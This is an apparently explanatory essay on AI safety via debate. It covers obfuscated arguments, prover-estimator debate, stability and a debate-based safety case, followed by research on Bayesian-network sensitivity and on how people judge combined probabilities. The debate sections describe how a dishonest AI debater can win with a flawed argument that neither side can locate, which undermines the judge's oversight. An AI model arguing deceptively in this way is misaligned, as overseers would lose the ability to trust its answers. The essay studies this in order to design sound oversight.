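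Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play, such debates can answer any question in PSPACE, even if the judge can do only short calculations. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which subclaim is false. For real debaters, Irving and colleagues rely on the hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

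### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano found that this hypothesis can fail. A dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is flawed, but neither side can find the flaw. They call this an obfuscated argument, and they saw it in their debates between people.

The simplest example uses a number with about 600 digits that is the product of two large primes. Quick tests show that it is not prime, so both debaters know it has factors, but no publicly known method can find them in a reasonable time. Alice claims that the number is prime anyway. A number that is not prime must have a factor no larger than its square root, so she splits the range up to the square root into 20 intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Nineteen of these claims are true, but Bob would have to factor the number to identify the false one.

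He can only guess. Alice splits the interval he picks into 20 smaller ones, and he guesses again. His chance of guessing correctly in every round is negligible, so the judge almost certainly ends up checking a number that is not a factor, and Alice wins with a false claim. If the intervals seem equally likely to contain the factor, both debaters give each of her 20 claims a credence of 0.95 but give the conclusion a credence of 0, because they know that exactly one of the claims is false.

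Bob could make his own case by running a primality test and proving that the test works. But Alice can then reply, as he did, that some step of the proof must be wrong, although she doesn't know which. In both debates, the judge sees a long argument that one side trusts and the other doesn't. When the judge checks a step, it is always true in Bob's argument and almost always true in Alice's.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat a real debate. Bob might persuade the judge that mistakes in a short proof are much easier to find than factors, so Alice's failure to find a mistake counts for more than his failure to find factors. Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe that is harder to recognize. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a claim A that is about as likely to be true as false, then argues for two steps, "A" and "if A, then F". In formal logic, exactly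 one step is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. Someone who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which step is false.

Alice can defend each step the same way, with a new claim each time. This gives her four steps, then eight, and after five rounds 32, exactly one of which is false. Someone who does not know whether the added claims are true should give each step a credence of about 0.97.

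Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for a random search to find a flaw, or so robust that only many flaws could overturn it. An earlier protocol, doubly-efficient debate, avoids obfuscation by making the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person can check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this a significant sacrifice, because the appeal of recursive debate is that nobody has to write everything out.

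### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead propose a protocol in which Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than find the flaw. Alice, the prover, has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong.

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives his probability that it is. Alice gets a small starting reward, which is larger on average the more Bob agrees with her.
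2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how the answer to one would change his view of the next.
4. A consistency check compares Bob's earlier probability for the current claim with the probability that his new answers imply. If they differ in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference. If they differ in the other direction, she loses in proportion to it.
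5. Alice chooses a subclaim. Unless it is simple enough for the judge, it becomes the current claim and the debate returns to step 2.
6. Once a subclaim is simple enough, Alice says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and the judge decides whether it is true. She gains or loses in proportion to the distance between Bob's probability and the judge's answer.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The rewards grow by a fixed factor in each round, so the judge's decision counts the most.

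Suppose the factor is 4 and the main claim is two levels above anything the judge can check. The starting reward is then at most 1/64, the two consistency checks have weights of 1/16 and 1/4, and the judge's decision has a weight of 1. If Alice correctly says the main claim is true and Bob agrees completely, she gets only 1/64, because he makes no errors for her to find.

If Bob instead says 0.20, he cuts her starting reward to an average of 0.003. Alice says that his probability is too low. If he then gives accurate probabilities for the subclaims, they imply that the main claim is true, and she collects 1/16 of the 0.80 difference. To avoid this, he has to underrate the subclaims too. Suppose Alice has split the claim so that hiding an error of 0.80 requires an error of at least 0.20 on some subclaim. She chooses that subclaim, and he faces the same decision with an error of 0.20 to hide.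 If the next split has the same property, he must be wrong by at least 0.05 about one of the claims the judge can check.

| When Bob starts giving accurate probabilities | Error this exposes | Weight | Alice's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set of subclaims | 0.80 | 1/16 | 0.05 |
| Second set of subclaims | 0.20 | 1/4 | 0.05 |
| Never, so the judge exposes him | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

Bob loses at least 0.05 whatever he does, and his lie saved him only about 0.013, so he would have done better to agree at the start.

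When Alice is the one lying, Bob can protect himself without finding her error. If she claims that none of the 20 intervals contains a factor, he can say that exactly one does and give each of her claims a probability of 0.95, which is consistent with his view that the number is not prime. If the judge could check an interval directly and Alice said that 0.95 was too low, she would gain 0.05 in 19 cases out of 20 and lose 0.95 in the other, so her average gain would be zero.

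Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do something similar against any strategy Alice uses. They start with a Bob who considers every combination of answers equally likely. Whenever Alice has a test that would distinguish his probabilities from the truth, they adjust the probabilities so that the test fails. After a limited number of adjustments, no such test remains, so she can't reliably say in which direction he is wrong.

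Nobody could carry out this construction, because each adjustment requires knowing the true answers. It proves only that a suitable Bob exists and needs limited extra computing power, so training would still have to find him. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports that small language models trained on the protocol did not learn reliably, though it did not test obfuscation. In a discussion of the work, Irving adds that Bob has to know what Alice knows. If she were a much stronger model, he might have no defense against her arguments.

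### Stability

In the example, Bob could not hide his lie because an error of 0.80 about the claim required an error of at least 0.20 about one of its subclaims. Stability makes this property precise. Suppose Bob's error on each subclaim is at most e, meaning that he gives the true answer a probability of at least 1 − e. The decomposition is ρ-stable if his error on the combined answer is then at most ρe, however he thinks the subclaims are related. In the example, ρ was 4.

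If a conclusion requires q subclaims and all of them are true, ρ equals q. Bob can say that at most one subclaim is false, that the probability of this happening is qe, and that each subclaim is equally likely to be the false one. His error is then e on each subclaim and qe on the conclusion, which is the largest error Adams's theorem allows.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun et al., 2026) describes a more robust rule. A judge will accept a claim if a majority of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it, and Alice says that two-thirds do. To overturn the majority, Bob has to suppose that at least a sixth of all the papers, or a quarter of those on Alice's side, should not count. If each of her papers fails with probability at most e, the average share that fails is at most e. The probability that a quarter or more fail is therefore at most 4e, even if they tend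 to fail together. So ρ is 4, and adding more papers does not change it as long as two-thirds of all the papers still support the claim.

What matters is the size of the majority.

| Share of subclaims that are true, when a majority is enough | ρ |
|---|---|
| All | 2 |
| Three-quarters | 3 |
| Two-thirds | 4 |
| 60 percent | 6 |
| 55 percent | 11 |
| 50 out of 99 | 50 |

If 50 of the 99 subclaims are true, a single error changes the result, so Bob can spread his doubt over all 50, just as he can when every subclaim must hold.

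Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that ρ equals fractional block sensitivity, a quantity computer scientists already used to study how much of a proof someone must read to check it. If the conclusion depends on the subclaims at all, ρ can't be less than 1, so no way of splitting a claim can guarantee that errors shrink. This is because Bob can always suppose that, with probability e, just enough subclaims fail together to overturn the conclusion, which makes his error on the conclusion e as well.

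### The price of each level

If errors can grow by a factor of ρ at one level, they can grow by ρᵈ over d levels. The rewards have to grow at the same rate so that Bob's penalty for the small error at the bottom is larger than the penalty he avoided by lying at the top. The judge's decision is worth at most 1, so the starting reward must be tiny. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can guarantee herself an average reward of 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, provided that her decompositions are stable and she can answer every subclaim correctly.

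| Rule at each level | Subclaims at each split | Levels | Claims at the bottom | ρ, rounded up | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both must hold | 2 | 10 | 1,024 | 2 | 1/2,048 |
| All must hold | 20 | 3 | 8,000 | 20 | 1/160,000 |
| Majority, two-thirds true | 99 | 3 | 970,299 | 4 | 1/256 |
| Majority, 50 out of 99 true | 99 | 3 | 970,299 | 50 | 1/6,250,000 |

If its majorities are large, an argument with nearly a million claims at the bottom can therefore be much easier to debate than one with 1,000.

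The guaranteed reward matters because it is Alice's only incentive to be honest. If she answers correctly on 90 percent of questions, Bob can limit her average reward to 90 percent of the guaranteed amount, plus a small error that depends on his computing power. That error has to be much smaller than the guaranteed reward, or lying might earn her just as much. In the proof, the computing Bob needs grows with the square of ρᵈ⁺¹. It also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split, so the theorem is practical only if Alice splits each claim into a few subclaims rather than 99.

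Li and colleagues propose a simpler protocol that avoids this exponential computation in cases such as the majority vote. Alice splits a claim into subclaims and states her answer to each. Bob can win at once by showing that ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, favoring those whose errors could matter most, and they debate that one next. If Alice is lying when she says two-thirds of the papers support her, at least a quarter of the papers she cites must fail, so picking one of them at random finds a failure at least a quarter of the time. Bob needs to know only how the subclaims combine, not which are false.

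The judge catches a lie over d levels with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With three levels and ρ of 4, that probability is 1 in 64, and about 190 debates would catch a liar with 95 percent confidence. If all 20 subclaims must hold at each of three levels, the probability falls to 1 in 8,000, and the same confidence requires about 24,000 debates. The bottom level has only 8,000 claims, so the judge would do better to check them all.

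This guarantee is stronger in some ways than the one for prover-estimator debate. It holds for each question, while the prover-estimator guarantee holds on average over many questions. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, so she must choose hers first.

Li and colleagues prove that any protocol must ask the judge a number of questions proportional to ρᵈ if the stability is ρ at every level and the claims at the bottom are all different, so better rules would not remove this requirement. The result assumes that a protocol can learn about the judge only by asking questions. A method that used knowledge of how the judge decides might do better, but they doubt that anyone could have such knowledge of human judgment.

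### Why delicate arguments lose even when they are true

Theorists call a protocol complete if true claims can win and sound if false ones cannot. Prover-estimator debate needs stability only to be complete.

Suppose the rewards still grow by a factor of 4, but Alice's true claim requires 20 subclaims, each of which requires 20 more. Bob again says 0.20. He can hide his error of 0.80 by giving each subclaim 0.96, then hide the error of 0.04 in a subclaim by giving each of the 20 claims under it 0.998. Both steps pass the consistency checks. The judge finds that one of the bottom claims is true, and Alice gains 0.002.

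Including her starting reward, she gets about 0.005. If she had denied the true claim and then said that Bob's probabilities were about right in every round, she would have received 0.0125, so the rules now reward her more for lying. Bob's error of 0.2 percentage points on each claim at the bottom has grown to 80 points on the conclusion, and his penalty from the judge's decision is too small to make up for it.

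Increasing the growth factor from 4 to 20 would restore the incentive to be honest, but it would cut the guaranteed reward from 1/64 to 1/8,000. The designers have to choose the factor in advance, and Alice can't expect to win with an argument more delicate than that factor allows.

False claims lose without any such condition. If one of the same 400 claims at the bottom is wrong and nobody can find it, 0.998 is roughly the right probability for each of them. Bob must be free to give these probabilities to defend himself against a false argument, but he can then use the same ones to cheat against a true argument, so a true argument of this form loses as well.

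Barnes, discussing *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a plain account of the protocol's first version, wrote that she did not think the protocol solved the original examples of obfuscation. Her concern had always been how to tell good long arguments from bad ones, since a judge can easily avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She would prefer a protocol that could detect whether the debaters would have been able to find a flaw if there had been one, which is what separates the proof of a primality test from the search for factors.

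Whether the loss matters depends on how often a true claim has only delicate arguments to support it, ones that a tiny change in one probability can overturn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think such arguments are unreliable if they rest on human judgment. They point out that researchers who combine many studies often check whether their conclusion still holds when they leave out any one study. A mathematical proof would fail this test if any step were left out, although people have good reason to trust proofs. Barnes thinks the honest debaters in her experiments might have been able to build more stable arguments by using more independent lines of evidence, but that some of what a model has learned may have no argument that is both compact and stable.

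### The 2026 correction

The first version of the theory, published in June 2025, gave a more optimistic account of how errors grow, and its main theorem was wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected it in July 2026 by changing the definition of stability.

The original definition used conditional probabilities, so it covered only estimators whose probability for each subclaim stayed within e of the truth whatever the answers to the earlier subclaims. The corrected definition uses marginal probabilities, meaning the probability of each subclaim without regard to the others. It therefore covers an estimator who thinks the subclaims are likely to fail together.

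The two definitions can give very different results. Suppose 66 of 99 papers support a claim and Bob's error on each is at most 0.1. Overturning the majority takes 17 failures. Under the original definition, Bob has to give the next paper at least a 0.9 probability of holding up even if the previous ten have failed, so the probability he gives to 17 or more failures can be at most about 1 in 5,000. Under the corrected definition, he can believe there is a 39 percent chance that a group of 17 papers, chosen at random, will all fail together. Each paper still has only a 10 percent chance of failing, but his error on the conclusion is nearly 2,000 times as large.

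The original theorem required errors to at least halve at each level. Brown-Cohen and Irving gave the example of someone who believes each subclaim with 90 percent probability and should therefore believe the main claim with, say, 95 percent. No decomposition can guarantee this halving when errors may be related in any way, because ρ is at least 1. If ρ is 4, a person who assigns 90 percent probability to each true subclaim might assign as little as 60 percent to the main claim.

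Barnes had observed that the first definition ruled out any argument in which errors accumulate, including a proof that depends on every step. The corrected theorem covers such arguments, but the reward it guarantees falls steeply as the number of steps and levels grows.

### Evidence with a shared flaw

Theorem 8.3 of the first version also gave a method for making arguments stable, which replaced each question to the judge with a majority vote over many independent pieces of evidence. The idea goes back to John von Neumann's work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warned that the protocol could not check whether the evidence was independent.

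*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, an August 2026 post by a self-described newcomer, examines what happens if the evidence is not independent. Suppose each piece of evidence is wrong 1 percent of the time, but all the pieces rely on the same assumption and are wrong whenever it is. A judge who examines them one at a time sees the same 1 percent error rate as with independent evidence. The majority of the pieces is also wrong 1 percent of the time, even if there are a million.

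A weaker connection also sets a limit. If any two of n pieces have errors with a correlation of c, and each piece's error has variance v, the variance of their average error is

v × (1 + (n − 1)c) / n.

If the pieces were independent, the variance of their average would be v/n. The n pieces are therefore equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)c) independent ones, which approaches 1/c as n grows. With a correlation of 0.01, 100 pieces are equivalent to about 50 independent ones and 1,000 to about 91, and the equivalent number never exceeds 100 however many pieces there are.

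The post's algebra is right about this limit, but the figure of 100 applies to averages and can be far too high for a majority vote. Suppose each piece is wrong 10 percent of the time. A majority of 100 independent pieces would almost never be wrong. With a correlation of 0.01, however, the majority of even an unlimited number of pieces could be wrong up to about 0.56 percent of the time, by Cantelli's inequality, which the post also uses. A majority of just seven independent pieces would be wrong less often, 0.27 percent of the time. When the correlation is weak, the worst case is a flaw that occasionally makes just over half of the pieces fail, because, for the same correlation, such a flaw can occur more often than one that makes every piece fail. The post instead presents its example, in which every piece fails at once, as the worst case.

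The objection does not affect the corrected theorem. Theorem 8.3 is no longer in the paper, and the new definition of stability allows for errors that occur together. With a two-thirds majority and an error of at most 1 percent on each piece, the error on the conclusion is at most 4 percent even if all the pieces share a flaw, but more evidence no longer lowers that limit.

A shared flaw can still mislead the judge. If the 66 supporting papers all use a faulty dataset and the judge can't detect the fault, the judge will approve whichever paper the debate reaches. The theorem assumes the judge's answers are correct, so the debaters earn rewards by agreeing with them. Stability limits how far Bob's errors can spread, but it doesn't correct errors that the judge makes on every paper.

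### The debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues, also published as a post by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), concerns an AI system that does AI research inside a sealed data center. It makes four main claims: that training has brought both debaters close to their best strategies, that debaters who play this way are rarely wrong, that further training during use will keep errors rare, and that a few errors could not cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

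Stability supports the claim that the debaters are rarely wrong. The sketch describes a full debate in which the debaters explore every argument and counterargument and a simulated human judge evaluates every branch. This debate would be infeasible to run, but UK AISI hypothesizes that it would produce true answers. Training can only approximate it, so the trained system will behave like the full debate with slightly altered probabilities. The safety case therefore has to show that the debate would still give true answers for most tasks after such small changes. Buhl and colleagues leave the space for this evidence blank because they are not yet sure how to provide it.

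The largest disturbance that can be allowed depends on ρ and on the depth of the debate. If ρ is 4, an error of 0.1 percentage points on each claim at the bottom could grow to 6.4 points over three levels. If ρ is 20, the theory sets no useful limit, because the bound is 800 points and an error can't exceed 100.

UK AISI suggests that stability may not be necessary for safety, because unstable arguments should get no answer. It lists relaxing the stability assumption as an open problem. One possibility is to turn an unstable argument into a stable one, but the safety case would then have to show that both arguments reach the same conclusion. The majority votes in Theorem 8.3 were an attempt to do this, but they reached the same conclusion only if the evidence was independent.

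The sketch was published before prover-estimator debate, and it left room for a proof that the protocol approximates the full debate. The corrected theorem, which allows errors to grow at every level, now has to serve as that proof. Buhl and colleagues also want experiments to test whether instability is a problem in practice, since most earlier tests of debate used simple protocols with few levels.

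## Computer experiments that disturb the numbers in a model

Researchers can test how much small errors matter by changing the numbers in a working model at random and measuring how far its conclusions move. When they did this with networks for medical diagnosis, even large errors did little harm on average. The same errors would do much more damage to a long argument that needs every one of its lemmas.

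### Random errors in medical diagnosis

Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues (1996), in *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities*, tested Bayesian networks for diagnosing liver and bile disease. *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?* (Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues, 2013; first presented in 1996) describes the main experiment, which used three networks with 42, 146 and 245 claims. Each network contained three kinds of probability. A prior is the chance that a patient has a disease before anyone examines them. A link is the chance that a disease produces a particular finding, such as abdominal pain. A leak is the chance that the finding appears for some other reason.

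They converted each probability to log-odds, added a random number drawn from a bell curve, and converted the result back. They used base-10 logarithms, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 typically multiplies or divides the odds by up to ten. The table shows how noise of various sizes would change a credence of 0.95. The medical experiment used the three largest sizes.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Typical change in the odds | Typical range for a credence of 0.95 |
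|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | up to 1.6 times | 0.92 to 0.97 |
| 0.5 | up to 3.2 times | 0.86 to 0.98 |
| 1 | up to 10 times | 0.66 to 0.995 |
| 2 | up to 100 times | 0.16 to 0.9995 |
| 3 | up to 1,000 times | 0.02 to 0.99995 |

On this scale, the cautious reader's 0.95 and the confident reader's 0.99 differ by 0.72, which is less than one standard deviation of the noise at the lowest noise level in the experiment.

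The researchers made ten noisy versions of each network for every combination of noise level and type of probability. They tested them on imaginary patients generated by the full medical system, so they knew which diseases each patient had. They scored each network by the probability it gave to the truth about each disease, averaged over all the patients. With no noise and every test result available, the average score was 0.978. Noise lowered the scores only modestly for its size. Noise in the links generally did the most harm, although noise in the priors and leaks caused a sharp drop at the highest noise level.

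Pradhan and colleagues also replaced "mild", "moderate" and "severe" in the networks with "present", which had no significant effect. When they included patients with diseases that a network did not cover, its performance fell modestly.

Random noise in the inputs can still push the conclusion in a particular direction. Suppose a disease produces a finding 80 percent of the time (the link) and other causes produce it 1 percent of the time (the leak). The finding is about 80 times as likely in a patient with the disease as in one without it. Multiplying the odds of the link by 100 raises that ratio only to about 100, but dividing them by 100 cuts it to about 5. Noise in the links therefore weakens the evidence on average, and the networks gave lower probabilities to diseases that patients had. Noise in the leaks tended to strengthen the evidence, which made the networks worse at ruling out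 diseases that patients did not have.

### Why the effect was small

Part of the explanation is how Henrion and colleagues scored the networks. In one of their examples, 70 percent of patients with certain findings have a disease. One network gives each of these patients a probability of 0.7. A noisy network gives 1.0 half the time and 0.4 the other half. Both networks assign the correct answer an average probability of 0.58, because the noisy one's errors cancel. But two doctors who used 1.0 and 0.4 for the same patient would be 60 percentage points apart. A stable average score therefore doesn't show that people using different noisy versions would agree.

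The networks also often ended up nearly certain, and Chan and Darwiche pointed out that probabilities close to 0 or 1 barely move. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 on a final answer typically doubles or halves the odds. Henrion and colleagues calculate that the average loss from this noise is never more than about 2 percentage points. The loss is zero when the correct answer is 0.5, because errors in either direction cancel. Yet people's credences would spread out most there, with one doctor perhaps at 0.33 and another at 0.67.

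Having many findings for each disease also helps. Suppose the odds of a disease start at 1 to 1,000 and each of 25 independent findings doubles them, which brings them to about 34,000 to 1. Suppose also that a doctor misjudges the strength of every finding by a factor of two, too high or too low at random. The errors partly cancel and typically combine to a factor of up to 32, so the doctor's final odds will probably be between 1,000 to 1 and a million to 1. Anywhere in that range, the doctor is more than 99.9 percent sure that the patient has the disease.

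### Later tests

Studies that looked beyond the average found more sensitivity. *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities* (Kipersztok and Wang, 2001) tested three networks for diagnosing faults in airplane systems and found that some were more sensitive than earlier work had suggested. Kipersztok and Wang recommended checking whether noise changes the order of the most probable causes. They also objected to very large log-odds noise, because it pushes a probability toward 0 or 1 instead of scattering it around its original value.

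Onisko and Druzdzel (2024), in *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters*, repeated the original experiment on Hepar II, a network that covers 11 liver diseases and came with 699 real patient records. The average probability of the true diagnosis rose as they added noise. They think this happened because the diseases are rare, and symmetric noise in the log-odds tends to raise small probabilities. But the noise also changed which disease looked most likely for individual patients.

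They then counted correct diagnoses in Hepar II and seven smaller medical networks. Noise reduced accuracy in all of them, but had little effect when its standard deviation was below about 0.2. This suggests that small slips do little harm, but the gap between the cautious and confident readers is more than three times that size. In Hepar II, noise in the laboratory tests reduced accuracy the most, probably because those tests are the most informative. Onisko and Druzdzel also mention an earlier study in which they rounded the numbers instead of adding noise, with minimal effect on accuracy.

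### The same noise in a long argument

The original networks combined causes in a way that tolerated errors in the numbers. A finding could appear if any one of its possible causes produced it, while the 20-lemma argument fails if any one lemma does. Diagnosis also works backward from findings that doctors have already observed. Henrion and colleagues warn that networks used for prediction may be more sensitive to errors. Multiplying the probabilities of 20 lemmas is more like prediction, since no later evidence corrects the result.

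Suppose the cautious reader starts with 0.95 for every lemma, and noise multiplies the odds of ten lemmas by ten and divides the odds of the other ten by ten. This is about the size of the mildest noise in the medical experiment. The first ten credences rise to 0.995, the other ten fall to 0.66, and the credence in the conclusion falls from 0.36 to about 0.01. The errors cancel in log-odds but not in the product, because a credence of 0.95 can rise by at most 5 points, while dividing its odds by ten lowers it by 29.

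Smaller errors cancel out much more fully. If two people each tossed a coin for each lemma to choose a credence of 0.95 or 0.99, their credences in the conclusion would typically differ by about 7 points rather than 46.

### Errors that lean one way

Having many independent findings does not protect against errors that all lean the same way. In the example with 25 findings, a second doctor might halve the likelihood ratio that the first doctor gives each finding, from 2 to 1. The second doctor would then treat every finding as worthless and leave the odds of disease at 1 to 1,000, while the first would be almost certain of the disease. If the errors had been the same size but random, both doctors would have been almost certain.

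Onisko and Druzdzel tested two kinds of one-directional error. They imitated overconfident experts by raising the largest probability in each set of alternatives and lowering the smallest, and underconfident experts by doing the reverse. Overconfidence reduced accuracy least in all eight networks, and underconfidence reduced it most. Druzdzel and Onisko had already found in *The Impact of Overconfidence Bias on Practical Accuracy of Bayesian Network Models* that Hepar II tolerated overconfidence better than underconfidence or random noise.

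Overconfidence can still be harmful in an argument. In a diagnostic network, it exaggerates evidence both for and against each disease, so the leading diagnosis often stays in the lead. In the 20-lemma argument, each lemma is more likely to hold than not, so overconfidence always favors the conclusion and can make it look probable when it is not. Counting correct diagnoses can also hide a change in confidence, because a network that gives the right disease a probability of 0.6 gets the same credit as one that gives it 0.99.

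The error most likely to separate two people in an argument is a tendency to adjust every number in favor of one conclusion, and none of these experiments tested it. Henrion and colleagues suggested studying systematic biases in judgment, but they added noise to each number independently.

Testing one number at a time would probably miss such a tendency. In the 20-lemma argument, for example, raising all the credences together moves the conclusion about 50% further than the separate changes would suggest. *Global sensitivity analysis of uncertain parameters in Bayesian networks* (2025) criticizes the common practice of one-at-a-time testing because it cannot detect the joint effects that changes to several numbers often have. The paper instead treats many of a network's numbers as uncertain at once.

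### Errors in the structure of a model

People can also disagree about which claims belong in a model and how they are connected. In a companion paper, *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Errors in Their Structure* (2024), Onisko and Druzdzel removed claims from eight medical networks, and removed or reversed arrows between claims. After each change, they recalculated the remaining probabilities from the original patient data.

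Most networks tolerated a few errors, but in three of the eight, removing the most informative claims immediately hurt performance. One network assessed fetal health, and the researchers scored how well it separated normal cases from the rest, with 1 being perfect and 0.5 no better than chance. Its score fell from 0.94 to 0.83 when they removed the most important 20 percent of its claims, and to 0.64 when they removed 40 percent. The researchers advise people who build such networks to focus on getting the structure right and worry less about precise numbers.

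Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, make a much stronger claim about nonlinear models, in which effects are not proportional to their causes. They argue that even the slightest error in the form of such a model undermines its ability to give probabilities that people can safely act on. In their example, a forecaster predicts the number of fish in a pond. If x is this week's population as a fraction of the most the pond can hold, the forecaster thinks next week's will be

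4x(1 − x).

The true rule is slightly different:

0.9 × 4x(1 − x) + 0.32 × x(1 − 2x² + x³).

The two rules' predictions from the same starting population never differ by more than 0.005 after one week. Frigg and colleagues took 1,024 starting populations, all close together, and used each rule to make a probability forecast from them. The two forecasts overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks, but hardly at all after eight. The forecaster gave what actually happened a very low probability.

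The errors grow because the forecaster's rule, on average, doubles a small difference each week. At that rate, a difference of 0.005 becomes 0.64 in seven weeks, which is most of the possible range. Frigg and colleagues repeated the test from 2,048 starting points. After eight weeks, the two forecasts were similar in only about a quarter of the cases, and in almost half they were about as far apart as in the first example.

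Even the four-week forecasts, which looked close, led to heavy losses when Frigg and colleagues simulated casinos that used them to set odds. The gamblers knew nothing the casinos did not, and each bet on outcomes whose odds fell within a fixed range. Of 2,048 casinos, each starting with £1 million, most went bust after a few rounds, and none lasted beyond about 40. The forecasts become more alike again by weeks 16 and 32, but only as they approach the pond's long-run pattern and lose their information about any particular week.

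Frigg and colleagues call this the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect, in which a tiny difference in starting conditions leads to a very different outcome. They think it is probably common. A system is structurally stable if a small change to its equations changes its behavior only slightly, and mathematicians have shown that many systems are not stable in this sense. Frigg and colleagues therefore want modelers to show that a model is stable before using it for prediction. But they acknowledge that they know of no proof that unstable models generally produce diverging probability forecasts.

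Winsberg and Goodwin (2016), in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, reply that the case against climate models is an argument by analogy and that most of its claims are overstated. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, develop the mathematical objections to that case. A system is structurally unstable if there is always at least one model close to it that behaves in a qualitatively different way, but almost all the other nearby models could still give excellent predictions. Models of the solar system, for example, are structurally unstable but predict very well.

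They also object to measuring the closeness of two models by their largest difference after one step. They prove that adding a small enough multiple of any bounded function to a rule like the one for the fish keeps it within any chosen distance of the original. So it is unsurprising that some nearby rule behaves very differently, and the example gives no reason to think that ordinary modeling errors resemble that rule. A similar question about what should count as close applies to Owhadi and colleagues' results on Bayesian brittleness.

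Nabergall and colleagues accept that small structural differences sometimes matter a great deal. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy struck New York, one weather model predicted the landfall very accurately while another predicted that the storm would head out to sea. But they report that most small changes to climate and weather models have little effect, and conclude that modelers must examine the evidence case by case. Bschir and Braunack-Mayer, in *Predicting under Structural Uncertainty*, think that Frigg and colleagues underrate the statistical tools for handling uncertainty about models, but that they are right about serious limitations in climate science. Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, maintain that the criticisms fail.

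The critics are right that one carefully chosen equation can't show how common the problem is. But it does show that near-agreement on every step does little to prevent a large disagreement over the conclusion when each step can widen the gap left by the one before. The fish rule can multiply a small gap by up to four in a week. The thresholds in the repackaged mortgage securities widened gaps in a similar way, but a chain of probable claims with agreed links does not.

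## Experiments on how people combine uncertain steps

Someone who gives each of 20 independent lemmas a credence of 0.95 should give the conclusion 0.36. Most people would probably give it a much higher number, since people in experiments with two to seven steps usually overestimate the chance that every step holds. People who agree about each step can still disagree about the conclusion because they combine the steps differently.

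### Overestimating the chance that everything holds

In Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), people chose between a bet on a single event and a bet on a series of events, as Tversky and Kahneman describe in *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1973). The first bet paid out if a person drew a red marble from a bag that was half red. The second paid out if the person drew red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 percent red, putting the marble back each time. A significant majority preferred the second bet, although its chance of winning was 0.48, compared with 0.50 for the first.

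People made the reverse mistake when one success was enough. They preferred the 0.50 bet to one with a 0.52 chance of winning, which paid out if they drew at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10 percent red. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people start from the probability of a single draw and adjust it too little. They warn that this makes long plans look too promising and complex machines look too safe.

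These bets show the direction of the error but not its size. To measure the size, Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, asked roughly 200 people in Oregon for numerical estimates. Most of them saw pictures of three spinners, each partly black, and estimated the chance that all three would stop on black. That chance can't be higher than the chance that the least likely spinner stops on black, but only 22 percent of people kept their estimates within this limit for all 12 sets of spinners.

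Fischhoff compared the 45 percent of people who broke the rule at most twice with the 27 percent who broke it at least ten times. The first group's estimates for the conclusion averaged 0.068 and the second group's 0.342, while the correct average was 0.048. Some of this difference comes from how he formed the groups, since breaking the rule means giving a high answer. But the groups had almost no disagreement about the lemmas, with significant differences in only 4 of 36 comparisons when they judged the spinners one at a time.

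How Fischhoff split up the probability influenced even the people who followed the rule. Three spinners that each have a 0.5 chance of landing on black have the same joint probability, 0.125, as three with chances of about 0.25, 0.59 and 0.84. On average, people gave sets of equal spinners about twice the probability they gave the most unequal sets.

### Averaging instead of multiplying

Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, tested whether people estimate the chance of two events both happening by taking a weighted average of their probabilities, with most of the weight on the lower one. For probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, giving the lower one 80 percent of the weight produces 0.56, while multiplying them gives 0.40.

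In the first experiment, 29 students in Basel watched a computer draw marbles from colored boxes. They then estimated the chance of drawing a particular kind of marble from one box, or particular kinds from two boxes at once. They overestimated the two-box chances by an average of 0.18. After they had seen twice as many draws, their estimates followed the true probabilities more closely, but they still overestimated by 0.17.

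In a second experiment, 20 of 41 students could see their own estimates for the single boxes while they judged the pairs, and the other 21 relied on memory. Those who could see their estimates overestimated by 0.08 on average, compared with 0.20 for the others. Averaging described the pair estimates better than multiplying did for 18 of the 21 students who relied on memory, but for only 10 of the 20 who could see their estimates.

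The students who could see their estimates also split into distinct groups. In the last round, eight of them rated a pair as more likely than one of its parts in under 10 percent of cases, while six did so in over 90 percent. Both groups were fairly consistent from one round to the next, so they seem to have used different methods rather than made random slips.

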